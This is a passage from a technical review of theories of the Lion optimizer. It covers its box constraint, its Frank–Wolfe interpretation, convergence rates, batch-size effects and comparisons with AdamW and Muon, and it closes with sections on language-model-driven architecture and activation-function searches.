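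The researchers also compared variants on large networks, taking $K$ to be the $\ell_p$ norm, $\big(\sum_i |z_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$, for several values of $p$ between 1 and 2. Setting $p = 1$ gives Lion, and $p = 2$ gives the variant that divides by length. In theory, each variant limits a different norm of the weights, $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The measured norms stayed within these limits in ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2.

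The sign version did best on ViT-B/16 and GPT-2, where smaller values of $p$ generally did better than larger ones. On ResNet-50 the order was reversed. The theory had not predicted either ranking, since it describes which problem each variant solves but not which problem is most useful for a given network.

Tuning also makes the comparison difficult. A sign update for a model with 87 million weights is about 9,300 times as long as a vector of length 1, so the variants need very different learning rates. For the same λ, the ball is also much smaller than the box.

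The ranking suggests that the search behind Lion may have chosen a sign update because it scored its candidates on small Transformers. As Chen, Liu and colleagues pointed out, ViT and GPT-2 are also Transformers, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. An earlier search by Bello and colleagues fits this explanation, since it used a convolutional proxy and produced PowerSign and AddSign, which keep the size of the gradient. The two searches also differed in their candidates and starting points, so a proper test would repeat the search for Lion with a convolutional proxy.

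### AdamW has nearly the same box

The box doesn't explain why Lion might do better than AdamW, because AdamW has the same one. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, showed that if AdamW trains on the full dataset at every step and its weights converge, they converge to a KKT point of the same problem, with the same limit of ±1/λ. The theorem also requires that the running average of squared gradients decay no faster than the running average of gradients, that the learning rate never rise, and that the sum of the learning rates over all steps be infinite.

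Xie and Li's result needs a separate proof because AdamW is not part of the Lion-K family. Its update also depends on the running average $v$ of squared gradients, and a single update can exceed 1. If a weight has had no gradient for a long time and then receives a gradient $g$, the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 give $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.001g^2$, so the update is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$. Xie and Li therefore derived a limit on the average update instead.

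Xie and Li tested this prediction by training a two-layer Transformer on the full text of a small dataset at each step. When AdamW's decay constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were 0.99 and 0.99, 0.999 and 0.999, or 0.9 and 0.95, the largest weight ended up within $1/\lambda$, as predicted. With the default 0.9 and 0.999, it did not stay within that limit. Their formula allows for this exception when $\eta\lambda$ is larger than $1 - \beta_2$, as it was here. In Adam without decoupled decay, the largest weight kept growing.

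So the box constraint follows from combining decoupled weight decay with updates of limited size. It describes Lion correctly, but it also roughly describes Lion's main rival, so it does not explain why Lion does better.

The size of the box could still matter. For ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation, the Google team used λ = 10 for Lion and λ = 1 for AdamW, so Lion's box was nominally ten times narrower (±0.1 rather than ±1). Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that a tight box may improve results on new data but worsen the training loss, a pattern Lion had shown on ViT-B/16 without augmentation. But noisy gradients make AdamW's typical updates much smaller than 1, and Xie and Li think its weights are then unlikely to reach the edge of its box. AdamW may therefore keep its weights in a similar range without a narrower box. Clipping AdamW's weights to ±0.1 after every step would show whether the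 narrower box contributes to Lion's lead.

Xie and Li offer a conjecture about why sign-like updates might beat gradient descent. The speed of an optimizer depends on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and this depends on how one measures distance. As an example they use

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{(x_i - x_i^*)^2}{i^2},$$

with every coordinate of the minimum $x^*$ between −1 and 1. The minimum fits into a box of ±1, but a ball may need a radius of 10 to contain it. The guaranteed error after a given number of steps is proportional to the smoothness constant times the square of this radius. For the box that is about 3.3 × 1, and for the ball it is 2 × 100, about 60 times as much, provided that both methods start inside their regions. In an experiment the sign update was indeed faster. If the losses of language models have a similar shape, this would be an advantage explanation,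 but the advantage would belong to Lion and AdamW alike.

Chen, Liu and colleagues could not tell whether a search program's discovery of an algorithm with such a rich theory was "a coincidence or due to some inherent necessity". They suspected that the design of the search space might make sound algorithms likely. The result for AdamW supports a more specific version of that idea. The search began with copies of AdamW, which already had nearly the same box constraint as Lion. As long as mutations left the weight decay alone and kept the updates from growing, the resulting algorithms had a box constraint too. The Lyapunov function requires more than this, but it exists for every convex $K$, so there were many ways for the search to find an optimizer that has one.

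### Steps towards a corner

A second description of Lion comes from a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for minimizing a function over a limited region. At each step, their method treats the function as a flat slope, finds the lowest point of that slope within the region, and moves part of the way towards it. In a box, the lowest point of a slope is always a corner. If the slope is $c$, the corner is $-\text{sign}(c)/\lambda$, and moving a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way there gives

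$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\text{sign}(c)}{\lambda}\right) = \theta - \eta\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta\big),$$

which is Lion's update. Chen, Liu and colleagues had noted the connection for Lion-K without momentum, and Xie and Li had proved it for sign updates without momentum. Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, which the ICML conference accepted for 2026, proved that Lion with both of its averages is exactly a Frank–Wolfe method for noisy gradients. The same method with a different norm gives Muon, a newer optimizer.

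In this description, each step of the ViT-B/16 run moves the weights at most a thousandth of the way to a corner of the box. For the large language model, the fraction is a millionth.

The Frank–Wolfe method also supplies a measure of progress, called the gap:

$$G(\theta) = \sum_i\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lambda} + \theta_i g_i\right),$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. Inside the box no term can be negative. A term is zero only if the gradient is zero or the weight sits at the wall towards which the loss pushes it, so the gap is zero exactly at the KKT points.

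Sfyraki and Wang also used their analysis to design a version of Lion that clips large gradients. With this version, a small language model trained on Shakespeare reached a validation loss of 1.47 in 2,950 steps, compared with 3,650 steps with Lion. The program that the search found also clipped gradients before the Google team simplified it.

### How fast Lion converges

Chen, Liu and colleagues proved that Lion makes progress, but their theorems assume exact gradients. For noisy gradients, the standard baseline is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Under common assumptions, the average length of its gradient after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. No method that uses only noisy gradients can improve on that power of $T$ without further assumptions.

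Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, proved a rate of $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$ for Lion, where $d$ is the number of weights. Inside the box, λ times the Frank–Wolfe gap shrinks at this rate. If the weight decay is too weak for the weights to reach the walls, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, $\|g\|_1$, shrinks at this rate instead. An earlier version of the second result also assumed that the loss grows without limit as the weights do. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, obtained the same rate without this assumption, and the current version of Dong and colleagues' paper also drops it.

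The factor $\sqrt{d}$ looks like a serious disadvantage, but the two rates measure the gradient differently. SGD's rate is for the ordinary length $\|g\|_2$, and

$$\|g\|_2 \le \|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2.$$

If the gradient is spread fairly evenly over the weights, $\|g\|_1$ is close to its upper limit of $\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$. For normally distributed entries, it is about $0.8\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ then cancels, and Lion's rate is the same as SGD's. If only a few weights have large gradients, Lion's guarantee is much worse. Dong and colleagues measured the ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$ in image networks and in the language models BERT and GPT-2, and found that it grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

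The table compares the guarantees. The memory of a running average is $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, as before.

| Result | What shrinks | Rate | Settings it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\lVert g\rVert_2$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | η proportional to $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Dong and colleagues, in the box | λ × gap | $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$ | memory proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, η to $d^{-1/2}T^{-3/4}$ |
| Dong and colleagues, away from the walls | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$ | the same, and $\eta\lambda \le 1/(2T)$ |
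| Jiang and Zhang | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$ | the same, and starting weights no larger than η |
| Jiang and Zhang, modified Lion | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/3}$ | two gradients per step, stronger smoothness |
| Sfyraki and Wang | gap | $T^{-1/2}$ | batches of $T$ examples |

The last rate is no faster than the others when measured by the number of gradients computed. With $T$ examples at each of $T$ steps, the method computes $T^2$ gradients, and the rate again scales as that number to the power −1/4. A run of 100,000 steps would need 100,000 examples in every batch, compared with the 4,096 that the Google team used for ViT-B/16.

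The other requirements are also far from common practice. For training that lasts 16 times as long, Dong and colleagues' theorem requires a memory four times as long and a learning rate eight times lower, whereas people usually keep Lion's constants at 0.9 and 0.99. If errors are independent from step to step, the average whose sign Lion takes then retains about 12 per cent of the noise in a single gradient, however long training lasts. The proofs require this share to shrink towards zero. The learning rate should also fall as the model grows. The Google team's language model had 87 times as many weights as ViT-B/16 and trained for about as many steps, so by the theorem's scaling alone its learning rate should have been about nine times lower, but both runs used the same peak rate.

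The weight decay is small enough in some runs but not others. For the language model, $\eta\lambda$ was 0.000001, below the required maximum of 0.000005. For ViT-B/16 it was 0.001, almost 200 times too high, so only the theorem for the box could apply. Jiang and Zhang's condition on the starting weights is stricter. With η = 0.0001, every weight would have to start within ±0.0001, while typical starting weights in a ReLU layer with 1,000 inputs are around 0.045 in size. The SGD theorem also prescribes a learning rate that depends on the length of the run, so Lion is not the only optimizer with a gap between theory and practice.

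Even where the conditions hold, the rates do not explain why Lion performs well. Lion and SGD have the same guaranteed rate, but in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the small GPT-2 model had a log perplexity of 3.28 on a new collection of text after 50,000 steps with Lion, and 7.89 with SGD. Some of that difference may come from SGD's learning rate, which they fixed at 0.0001 for all the language models.

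The rates also fail to distinguish Lion from simpler sign methods. To get their cleanest bound, Dong and colleagues set Lion's two constants equal, which turns it into Signum with weight decay. Jiang and Zhang's conditions allow equal constants as well. In Sfyraki and Wang's theorem, the term for noise is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta_1}{(1-\beta_2)\,\beta_2} + 1,$$

which is about 92 for Lion's default constants and 1 if Lion uses no momentum at all. In the Google team's image experiments, however, taking the sign of a single average did worse than AdamW, and Lion did better than both.

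## What theories of Lion predicted about batch size and new optimizers (2018–2026)

Convergence theorems do not distinguish Lion from simpler sign methods. However, theorists showed in 2018 and 2019, before the search that found Lion, that sign updates can go wrong when each gradient is computed from too few examples, and this can be tested on all of these methods.

### Why a small batch can give the wrong sign

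Suppose the gradient for one weight is +9 on a tenth of the training examples and −0.5 on the rest. The average is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the weight should decrease. With one example per step, gradient descent makes a large correct move one time in ten and small wrong moves the rest of the time, and the weight decreases on average. A sign update ignores the gradient's size and moves the weight by the same amount each step. It raises the weight nine times out of ten, so the weight increases on average.

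In a batch of $n$ examples, of which $k$ have a gradient of +9, the batch average is positive if $9k > 0.5(n-k)$, or $k > n/19$. In a batch of 16, one such example is enough, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81 per cent. The last column of the table gives AdamW's typical update for the same weight, which is the mean gradient divided by the gradient's root mean square.

| Batch size | Sign of the batch gradient is right | AdamW's update, as a share of a full step |
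|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.53 |
| 64 | 89% | 0.78 |
| 256 | over 99% | 0.93 |

AdamW takes shorter steps when gradients are noisy because the noise makes its denominator larger, while a sign method always takes a full step, even when that step is probably in the wrong direction.

In 2018 Bernstein and colleagues proved a guarantee for signSGD that required batches as large as the number of training steps. In 2019 Karimireddy and colleagues constructed a simple convex problem on which signSGD fails to converge, as *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* recounts. Their remedy was error feedback, which saves the information lost by taking the sign and adds it to the next step.

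This problem affects Lion less than signSGD, because Lion takes the sign of an average over many steps. If the true gradient in the example stays at 0.45 for several hundred steps, Lion with its default constants gets the sign right about 98 per cent of the time, even with a batch size of one. In real training the gradient changes as the weights move, so averaging over past steps can only partly replace a large batch. The theory therefore implies that small batches should hurt sign methods, but it does not specify how small a batch must be to hurt Lion.

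### Larger batches helped Lion, but not only Lion

The Google team reported in 2023 that Lion's gain over AdamW grew with batch size. This counts as a novel prediction of the older theory because that theory predates Lion.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, training 2,900 models in all. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model with three batch sizes. With 16,000 tokens per batch, six optimizers beat AdamW in the shortest runs, but Lion and Signum were not among them. With 131,000 tokens, Lion and Signum beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind it in the longest. With 262,000 tokens and the same total amount of text, Signum was about level with AdamW even in a long run, and Lion was among the better optimizers.

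Because Signum improved as well, the prediction concerns sign methods in general rather than what distinguishes Lion from them. It may also apply more widely, since two optimizers that do not take signs gained a lot from larger batches too: MARS, which reduces the noise in an AdamW-like update, and Prodigy, which sets its own learning rate. Lion can also improve without a larger batch. When Semenov and colleagues raised the learning rate more slowly at the start, Lion overtook AdamW in the long run with 131,000 tokens per batch. They note that in earlier experiments by others, Lion and Signum had instead become worse at batch sizes above this one.

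In a related 2023 experiment, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam's lead over gradient descent grew with batch size, and that with very large batches Adam behaved much like sign descent with momentum. This is because AdamW's update approaches a full step as the noise falls, as the table's last column shows. That explains why Lion should catch up with AdamW in large batches, but not why it would pull ahead, so the growing gain that the Google team reported needs a further explanation.

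### Heavy-tailed noise

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* proposes a cause specific to language. A few words are very common and most are rare (Zipf's law). A rare word seldom affects a given weight, but its gradient can be large when it appears. If extreme gradients are common enough, the noise has no finite variance, and the usual convergence proof for gradient descent no longer applies.

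These rare, large gradients caused the wrong sign in the example above. Here they are a reason to use the sign, because a sign update limits how far one extreme gradient can move the weights. Which effect is larger depends on how much the optimizer averages gradients before it takes the sign.

For each weight $i$ and some $p$ between 1 and 2, the theory assumes that

$$E\,|g_i - \nabla_i f|^p \le \sigma_{0,i}^p + \sigma_{1,i}^p\,|\nabla_i f|^p,$$

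where $g_i$ is the measured gradient and $\nabla_i f$ the true one. Ordinary finite variance is the case $p = 2$, and a smaller $p$ allows more extreme values. The last term lets the noise grow with the gradient. Under this assumption and a smoothness condition, the average of $\|\nabla f\|_1$ after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-\frac{p-1}{3p-2}}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is the familiar $T^{-1/4}$. For $p = 1.5$ it is $T^{-1/5}$, so halving the bound takes 32 times as many steps instead of 16. The theorem's conditions are also easier to satisfy than those of earlier theorems for Lion, since the weights may start anywhere within a third of the limit $1/\lambda$ that weight decay places on them.

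*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* gives the same rate for Signum as for Lion, so the theorem cannot explain why Lion would do better than Signum. The theorem has no counterpart for AdamW, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that AdamW does worse. In the paper's experiments on GPT-2 models, the measured noise fitted the assumption, and Lion learned 1.07 times as fast as AdamW and Muon 1.32 times as fast. These experiments do not show that the noise explains the speedups. Testing that would require making the tails lighter, for instance by removing rare words from the text, and checking whether Lion's lead shrinks.

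Later measurements make infinite variance look unlikely. *LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026) estimated a tail index for the gradient noise of a language model with 124 million parameters. With a tail index $a$, the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-a}$, and the variance is infinite only if $a$ is 2 or less. The estimates were between 34 and 68 with 32 sequences per batch, and between 10.6 and 23 with two. They were based on the length of the whole noise vector, which in a limited sample could hide extreme values in a few weights. The assumption still holds with $p = 2$, but the theorem then gives the ordinary rate, so heavy tails no longer explain anything.

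Kunstner and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They found that Adam kept its lead over gradient descent even when each step used the full dataset, which removes sampling noise. In 2024 they traced the lead to rare words in a different way. Under gradient descent, the loss on infrequent words falls much more slowly than the loss on common ones, so Zipf's law may matter even without noise.

If heavy-tailed noise were the main cause, sign methods should also gain more on text than on images, where gradient noise is milder. But in published results, Lion made clear gains on image Transformers and tied on Google's largest text dataset. Muon shows a similar pattern in small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared it with AdamW on equal amounts of data, using validation loss averaged over all of training. Muon lowered this average by 3 to 4 per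 cent on text and by 17 to 22 per cent on images. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because text can't be predicted perfectly, which keeps its loss well above zero.

### Lion against a well-tuned AdamW

It is doubtful whether Lion has an advantage to explain on language tasks. Independent researchers have found a much smaller speed-up than the 1.5 to 1.6 times that the Google team reported.

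In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave each method the same computing time and lowered the learning rate fully by the end. A model scores much better once its learning rate has come down, so a baseline measured halfway through its schedule looks worse than it is. After 24 hours, a BERT model trained with Lion averaged 71.4 on the GLUE language tests, against 77.9 with AdamW. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, the difference between the two was within the variation between seeds. Lion matched AdamW's training loss for some time budgets, so slower learning alone does not explain its lower GLUE scores.

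Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, trained models of 2.7 billion parameters with batches of four million tokens, which should suit a sign method like Lion. Lion trained models fastest at first and needed the fewest GPU hours, but AdamW overtook it and produced the most accurate model on every architecture. They ran each setting only once. They tuned the learning rates on models of 50 million parameters, and Lion was more sensitive than AdamW to small errors in the learning rate.

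Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) did the most careful tuning, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time until no change improved the result, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so a comparison that gives both the same value is unfair to one of them. Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it fell further behind as models grew.

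| Comparison | Parameters | Tokens per batch | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | 120 million | 197,000 | similar training loss at some budgets, lower GLUE scores |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 262,000 | at least as good |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 1 million | no advantage |
| Schlotthauer and colleagues | 2.7 billion | 4 million | faster at first, less accurate in the end |
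| Wen and colleagues | 130 to 520 million | at least 400,000 | at most 5% slower, sometimes faster |

Batch size alone cannot explain this pattern, because the runs with the two largest batches had disappointing results. Those runs also had the largest models, and one known difficulty with larger models is setting the learning rate. When Semenov and colleagues went from 124 to 210 million parameters, AdamW's best settings stayed the same, but Lion and Signum needed half the learning rate. The direction of this change agrees with the theorem of Dong and colleagues, in which Lion's learning rate falls as the number of weights grows.

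A poorly tuned baseline can create an advantage as large as the one first reported for Lion. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in an AdamW training recipe that many optimizer papers had used, and a model with 100 million parameters trained twice as fast.

If Lion's advantage on language is somewhere between a small loss and a gain of 7 per cent, theories of that advantage have little to explain. This weakens the heavy-tailed account most, because it assumes that sign methods beat AdamW on language, though it may still apply to Muon. The regularization explanation is less affected, because its best evidence comes from image models trained without strong augmentation, which none of these comparisons include. The results don't affect the proof that Lion solves a constrained problem, because the proof doesn't depend on how Lion ranks against other optimizers.

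### Muon and the order of events

Muon has a stronger record than Lion, and it came from theory instead of a search. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It applies to weight matrices and updates each one as a whole, whereas Lion updates every entry separately.

The idea behind it is to ask which small change $S$ of the weights lowers the loss fastest. If $G$ is the gradient matrix, the change in loss is roughly $\langle G, S\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, so one wants

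$$\min_{\|S\| \le 1}\ \langle G, S\rangle.$$

The answer depends on the norm that defines "small". If no entry of $S$ may exceed 1 in size, the best choice is $-\text{sign}(G)$, the sign update. Muon limits the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which $S$ can stretch a vector. Any matrix can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the stretch factors, called singular values. The best choice is then $-UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1.

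A small example shows how much the two can differ:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{sign}(G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. Muon's update scales both equally. The sign update stretches (1, 1) by 2 and sends (1, −1) to zero, so it makes no progress in the weaker direction.

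Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short formula, usually five times. Each round replaces each singular value $s$ with $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, both among Muon's inventors, worked out this view of optimizers as steepest descent under different norms in 2024. Bernstein had also led the work on signSGD, so one line of theory connects sign updates to Muon without involving the theory of Lion. The Lion-K family, published in 2023, is general enough to contain Muon. Choosing the sum of a matrix's singular values as the function $K$ would have produced Muon with weight decay a year earlier.

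Chen, Li and Liu (2025) later made that connection in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, which proved that Muon with decoupled weight decay is the member of the family with this $K$. Chen and Liu had also worked on Lion-K. With weight decay, Muon minimizes the loss under the constraint that no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of $1/\lambda$. The proof includes momentum and weight decay, which the earlier derivation from norms left out, so it covers Muon as people use it. It explains Muon after the fact rather than predicting it, since Chen, Li and Liu already knew the optimizer and how well it worked. The developers of the language model Moonlight had also added weight decay to Muon earlier in 2025, before the proof, and the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found that this gave a large improvement at all three model sizes they tested.

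Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrinks in careful comparisons, though less than Lion's. Wen and colleagues found that a well-tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as Muon at 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon's lower loss no longer improved its average score on ten language tests (66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW). Their fitted curves suggest that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 training tokens per parameter.

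In the small language models of Akhtar and colleagues, Muon did better than AdamW when both trained on the same amount of data. When both trained for the same amount of time, AdamW's average loss was 3 to 7 per cent lower, because Muon's optimizer steps took more than half of its training time. The tests used a basic implementation on one GPU, where these steps take unusually long. Large developers evidently still find Muon worthwhile, since the Chinese language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 use it or variants of it.

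### Optimizers built with the theory in hand

Some of the Lion-K researchers used their analysis to propose Cautious Lion and Cautious AdamW in 2024. Momentum can push a weight in a direction that would increase the loss, according to the current gradient. A cautious optimizer skips the update for any such weight. This takes one line of code. Each remaining update then lowers the loss if the step is small enough, and the quantity that the Lion-K proof uses to measure progress still never rises.

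The rule closely resembles AddSign, the searched optimizer that drops a gradient when its sign disagrees with the running average. Bello and colleagues could only call that comparison of signs intuitive, but the later theory gives a reason for it. The gain in speed seems modest. Wen and colleagues tested only the AdamW version, for which the original claim was a speed-up of up to two times. They found it slightly better than AdamW in most settings, and no optimizer of its kind reached an average speed-up of 1.2 times.

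A different theory addressed Muon's shrinking lead. Since the size of many weight matrices hardly affects the output of a normalized network, weight decay can matter there only through how fast the weights change direction. Suppose the updates have length $U$ and are independent of one another. Each step adds $\eta^2U^2$ to the squared length $R^2$ of the weights, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda R^2$. At balance,

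$$R = U\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\eta U}{R} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda},$$

so the weights turn by an angle that depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, concluded that one might as well set this angle directly. Their method, Hyperball, drops weight decay and keeps the length of each weight matrix and of each update fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters it raised Muon's gain over AdamW from about 10 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent. The best learning rate also changed by a factor of only 1.4 across a wide range of depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 under weight decay.

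Hyperball does not draw on Lion-K, and its success supports a different explanation of weight decay. In the Lion-K theory, weight decay sets the limits within which the optimizer minimizes the loss. In Hyperball's theory, weight decay implicitly controls the speed of learning for matrices. Both explanations can be true, but the second has led to the larger measured gain.

LionMuon takes a Muon step every $P$ steps and a Lion step otherwise, so it runs Muon's computationally heavy calculation less often. Bolatov and colleagues proved a bound on the computation this requires and measured the bound's constants during training. Without counting the computation saved by each Lion step, the bound was 0.61 times that of pure Muon for $P = 2$ and 0.38 times for $P = 5$.

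In experiments on models with 124 and 355 million parameters, both versions reached a lower loss than Muon, AdamW, Lion and Signum. On four GPUs, LionMuon reached Muon's final loss with about 20 per cent less computation and in 20 to 30 per cent less time. In theory, the learning rate for Muon steps should also be about 67 times that for Lion steps, and the best ratios in the experiments were between 10 and 100. The theory did not help in choosing $P$, because its bound keeps falling as Muon steps become rarer, whereas the measured loss was flat between $P = 2$ and $P = 5$ and rose at $P = 20$.

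Part of the improvement came from Lion's two averages of past gradients, which the Google team's search had found. Bolatov and colleagues compared LionMuon with a version with only one average. On one text dataset, the two averages contributed about as much as the alternation between steps, and on another they accounted for the whole gain. The convergence theorems give no reason to expect this, although the Google team had seen a similar difference on images.

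## Components that language models propose with reasons (2024–2026)

The searches that found Swish, NASNet and Lion produced no explanations for their results. In newer searches, a language model writes the code for each candidate and can also explain why the candidate should work before it is trained. An explanation written before training cannot have been adjusted to fit the result. If the system records these explanations, researchers can count how often they lead to correct predictions.

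### ASI-Arch and linear attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary self-attention compares every word with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses a memory of fixed size instead. In DeltaNet, the baseline for the search, the memory is a matrix $S$ that should return a value $v$ for a key $k$. For each new token, the network corrects part of the error:

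$$S_{\text{new}} = S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top.$$

If $k$ has length 1 and $\beta$ is one half, the correction halves the error for that key.

In each round, a language model called the Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far, summaries of others and extracts from about a hundred papers. It rewrites the layer's code and states a motivation. Other programs reject designs that repeat old ideas or contain errors. An Engineer trains a network of 20 million parameters, and an Analyzer writes a report on the result for later rounds. A third of the score comes from a language model's opinion of the design, including how elegant and novel the design is.

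The search tested 1,773 candidates, and 1,350 passed its filters by doing better than DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five averaged 52.01 on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for the hand-designed Mamba2. They base their statement that the gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's on these scores. The average of all five was 51.60, only 0.22 points above Mamba2, and one of them scored below Mamba2.

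Differences of this size are hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, a hand-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but 0.58 lower at 1.3 billion, though on a different set of tests. Scores from the small training runs also predicted scores from the larger ones poorly. Of the 105 designs, the one that scored highest at 20 million parameters (40.69) reached 43.38 at 340 million, while the one that scored highest at 340 million (44.58) had scored only 37.03 at 20 million.

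All the large models trained on the same amount of text, which favours the new designs. The new designs processed 18 to 32 per cent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time. They also needed at least 40 per cent more memory.

The published reruns come from the same team. Two shorter searches with another language model reached similar best scores, which supports the search method but not the final models' lead. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a successor system, reports the same comparison with Mamba2. The original paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, likened the designs to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, but the revised abstract drops the analogy.

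ASI-Arch stored a motivation for every candidate, and its Analyzer is instructed to compare expectations with results. The archive should therefore contain well over a thousand scored predictions, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many were correct. They asked a language model where the design ideas came from, and it attributed 51.7 per cent to the papers, 38.2 per cent to earlier experiments and 10.1 per cent to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original thought was 6.6 per cent.

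### A wrong comment on a good activation function

The 2017 search for Swish could combine only functions from a fixed list. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) allowed any Python function within a compute limit. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite the best programs found so far. Starting from ReLU, it proposed new functions, trained small networks with them on artificial data, and scored each function by how well its network did on inputs outside the training range. For example, a network might learn a polynomial on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and be tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1.

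The search soon rediscovered Swish and GELU. Later it produced elaborate functions that used statistics of the whole batch and overfitted the artificial data. Vitvitskyi and colleagues chose nine functions, including GELU, to test on standard tasks. The table shows some of the results. Lower is better in the first results column, and higher is better in the others. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned an algorithm can apply it to larger inputs, and ogbg-molhiv tests predictions about unfamiliar molecules.

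| Function | Error on artificial data (× 1,000) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) | CLRS-30 (%) | ogbg-molhiv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 75.8 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 76.5 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8 | 73.9 | 88.7 | 77.6 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 75.5 |

Turbulent, which uses batch statistics, had by far the lowest error of these on the artificial data but did worst on every standard task. GELU-Sinc beat GELU on the two tasks that require generalizing to new kinds of input, but scored 0.6 points lower on ImageNet.

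The language model also wrote comments in its code that explain each function. GELU-Sinc multiplies GELU by $1 + \tfrac12\,\text{sinc}(x)$, where $\text{sinc}(x) = \sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$. According to the comment, this confines the oscillations to a region around zero. Algebra contradicts it. Since GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$,

$$x\,\Phi(x)\left(1 + \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right) = \text{GELU}(x) + \frac{\Phi(x)\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi}.$$

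For large positive inputs $\Phi(x)$ approaches 1, so the wave continues forever with a height of about 0.16. It dies out only on the negative side. Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that periodic terms help outside the training range because the same pattern recurs there. If they are right, GELU-Sinc has this useful property because its wave persists, contrary to the comment.

They call the validity of such comments questionable but think the comments can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. They did not count how many of the comments were correct.

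### How often the predictions held

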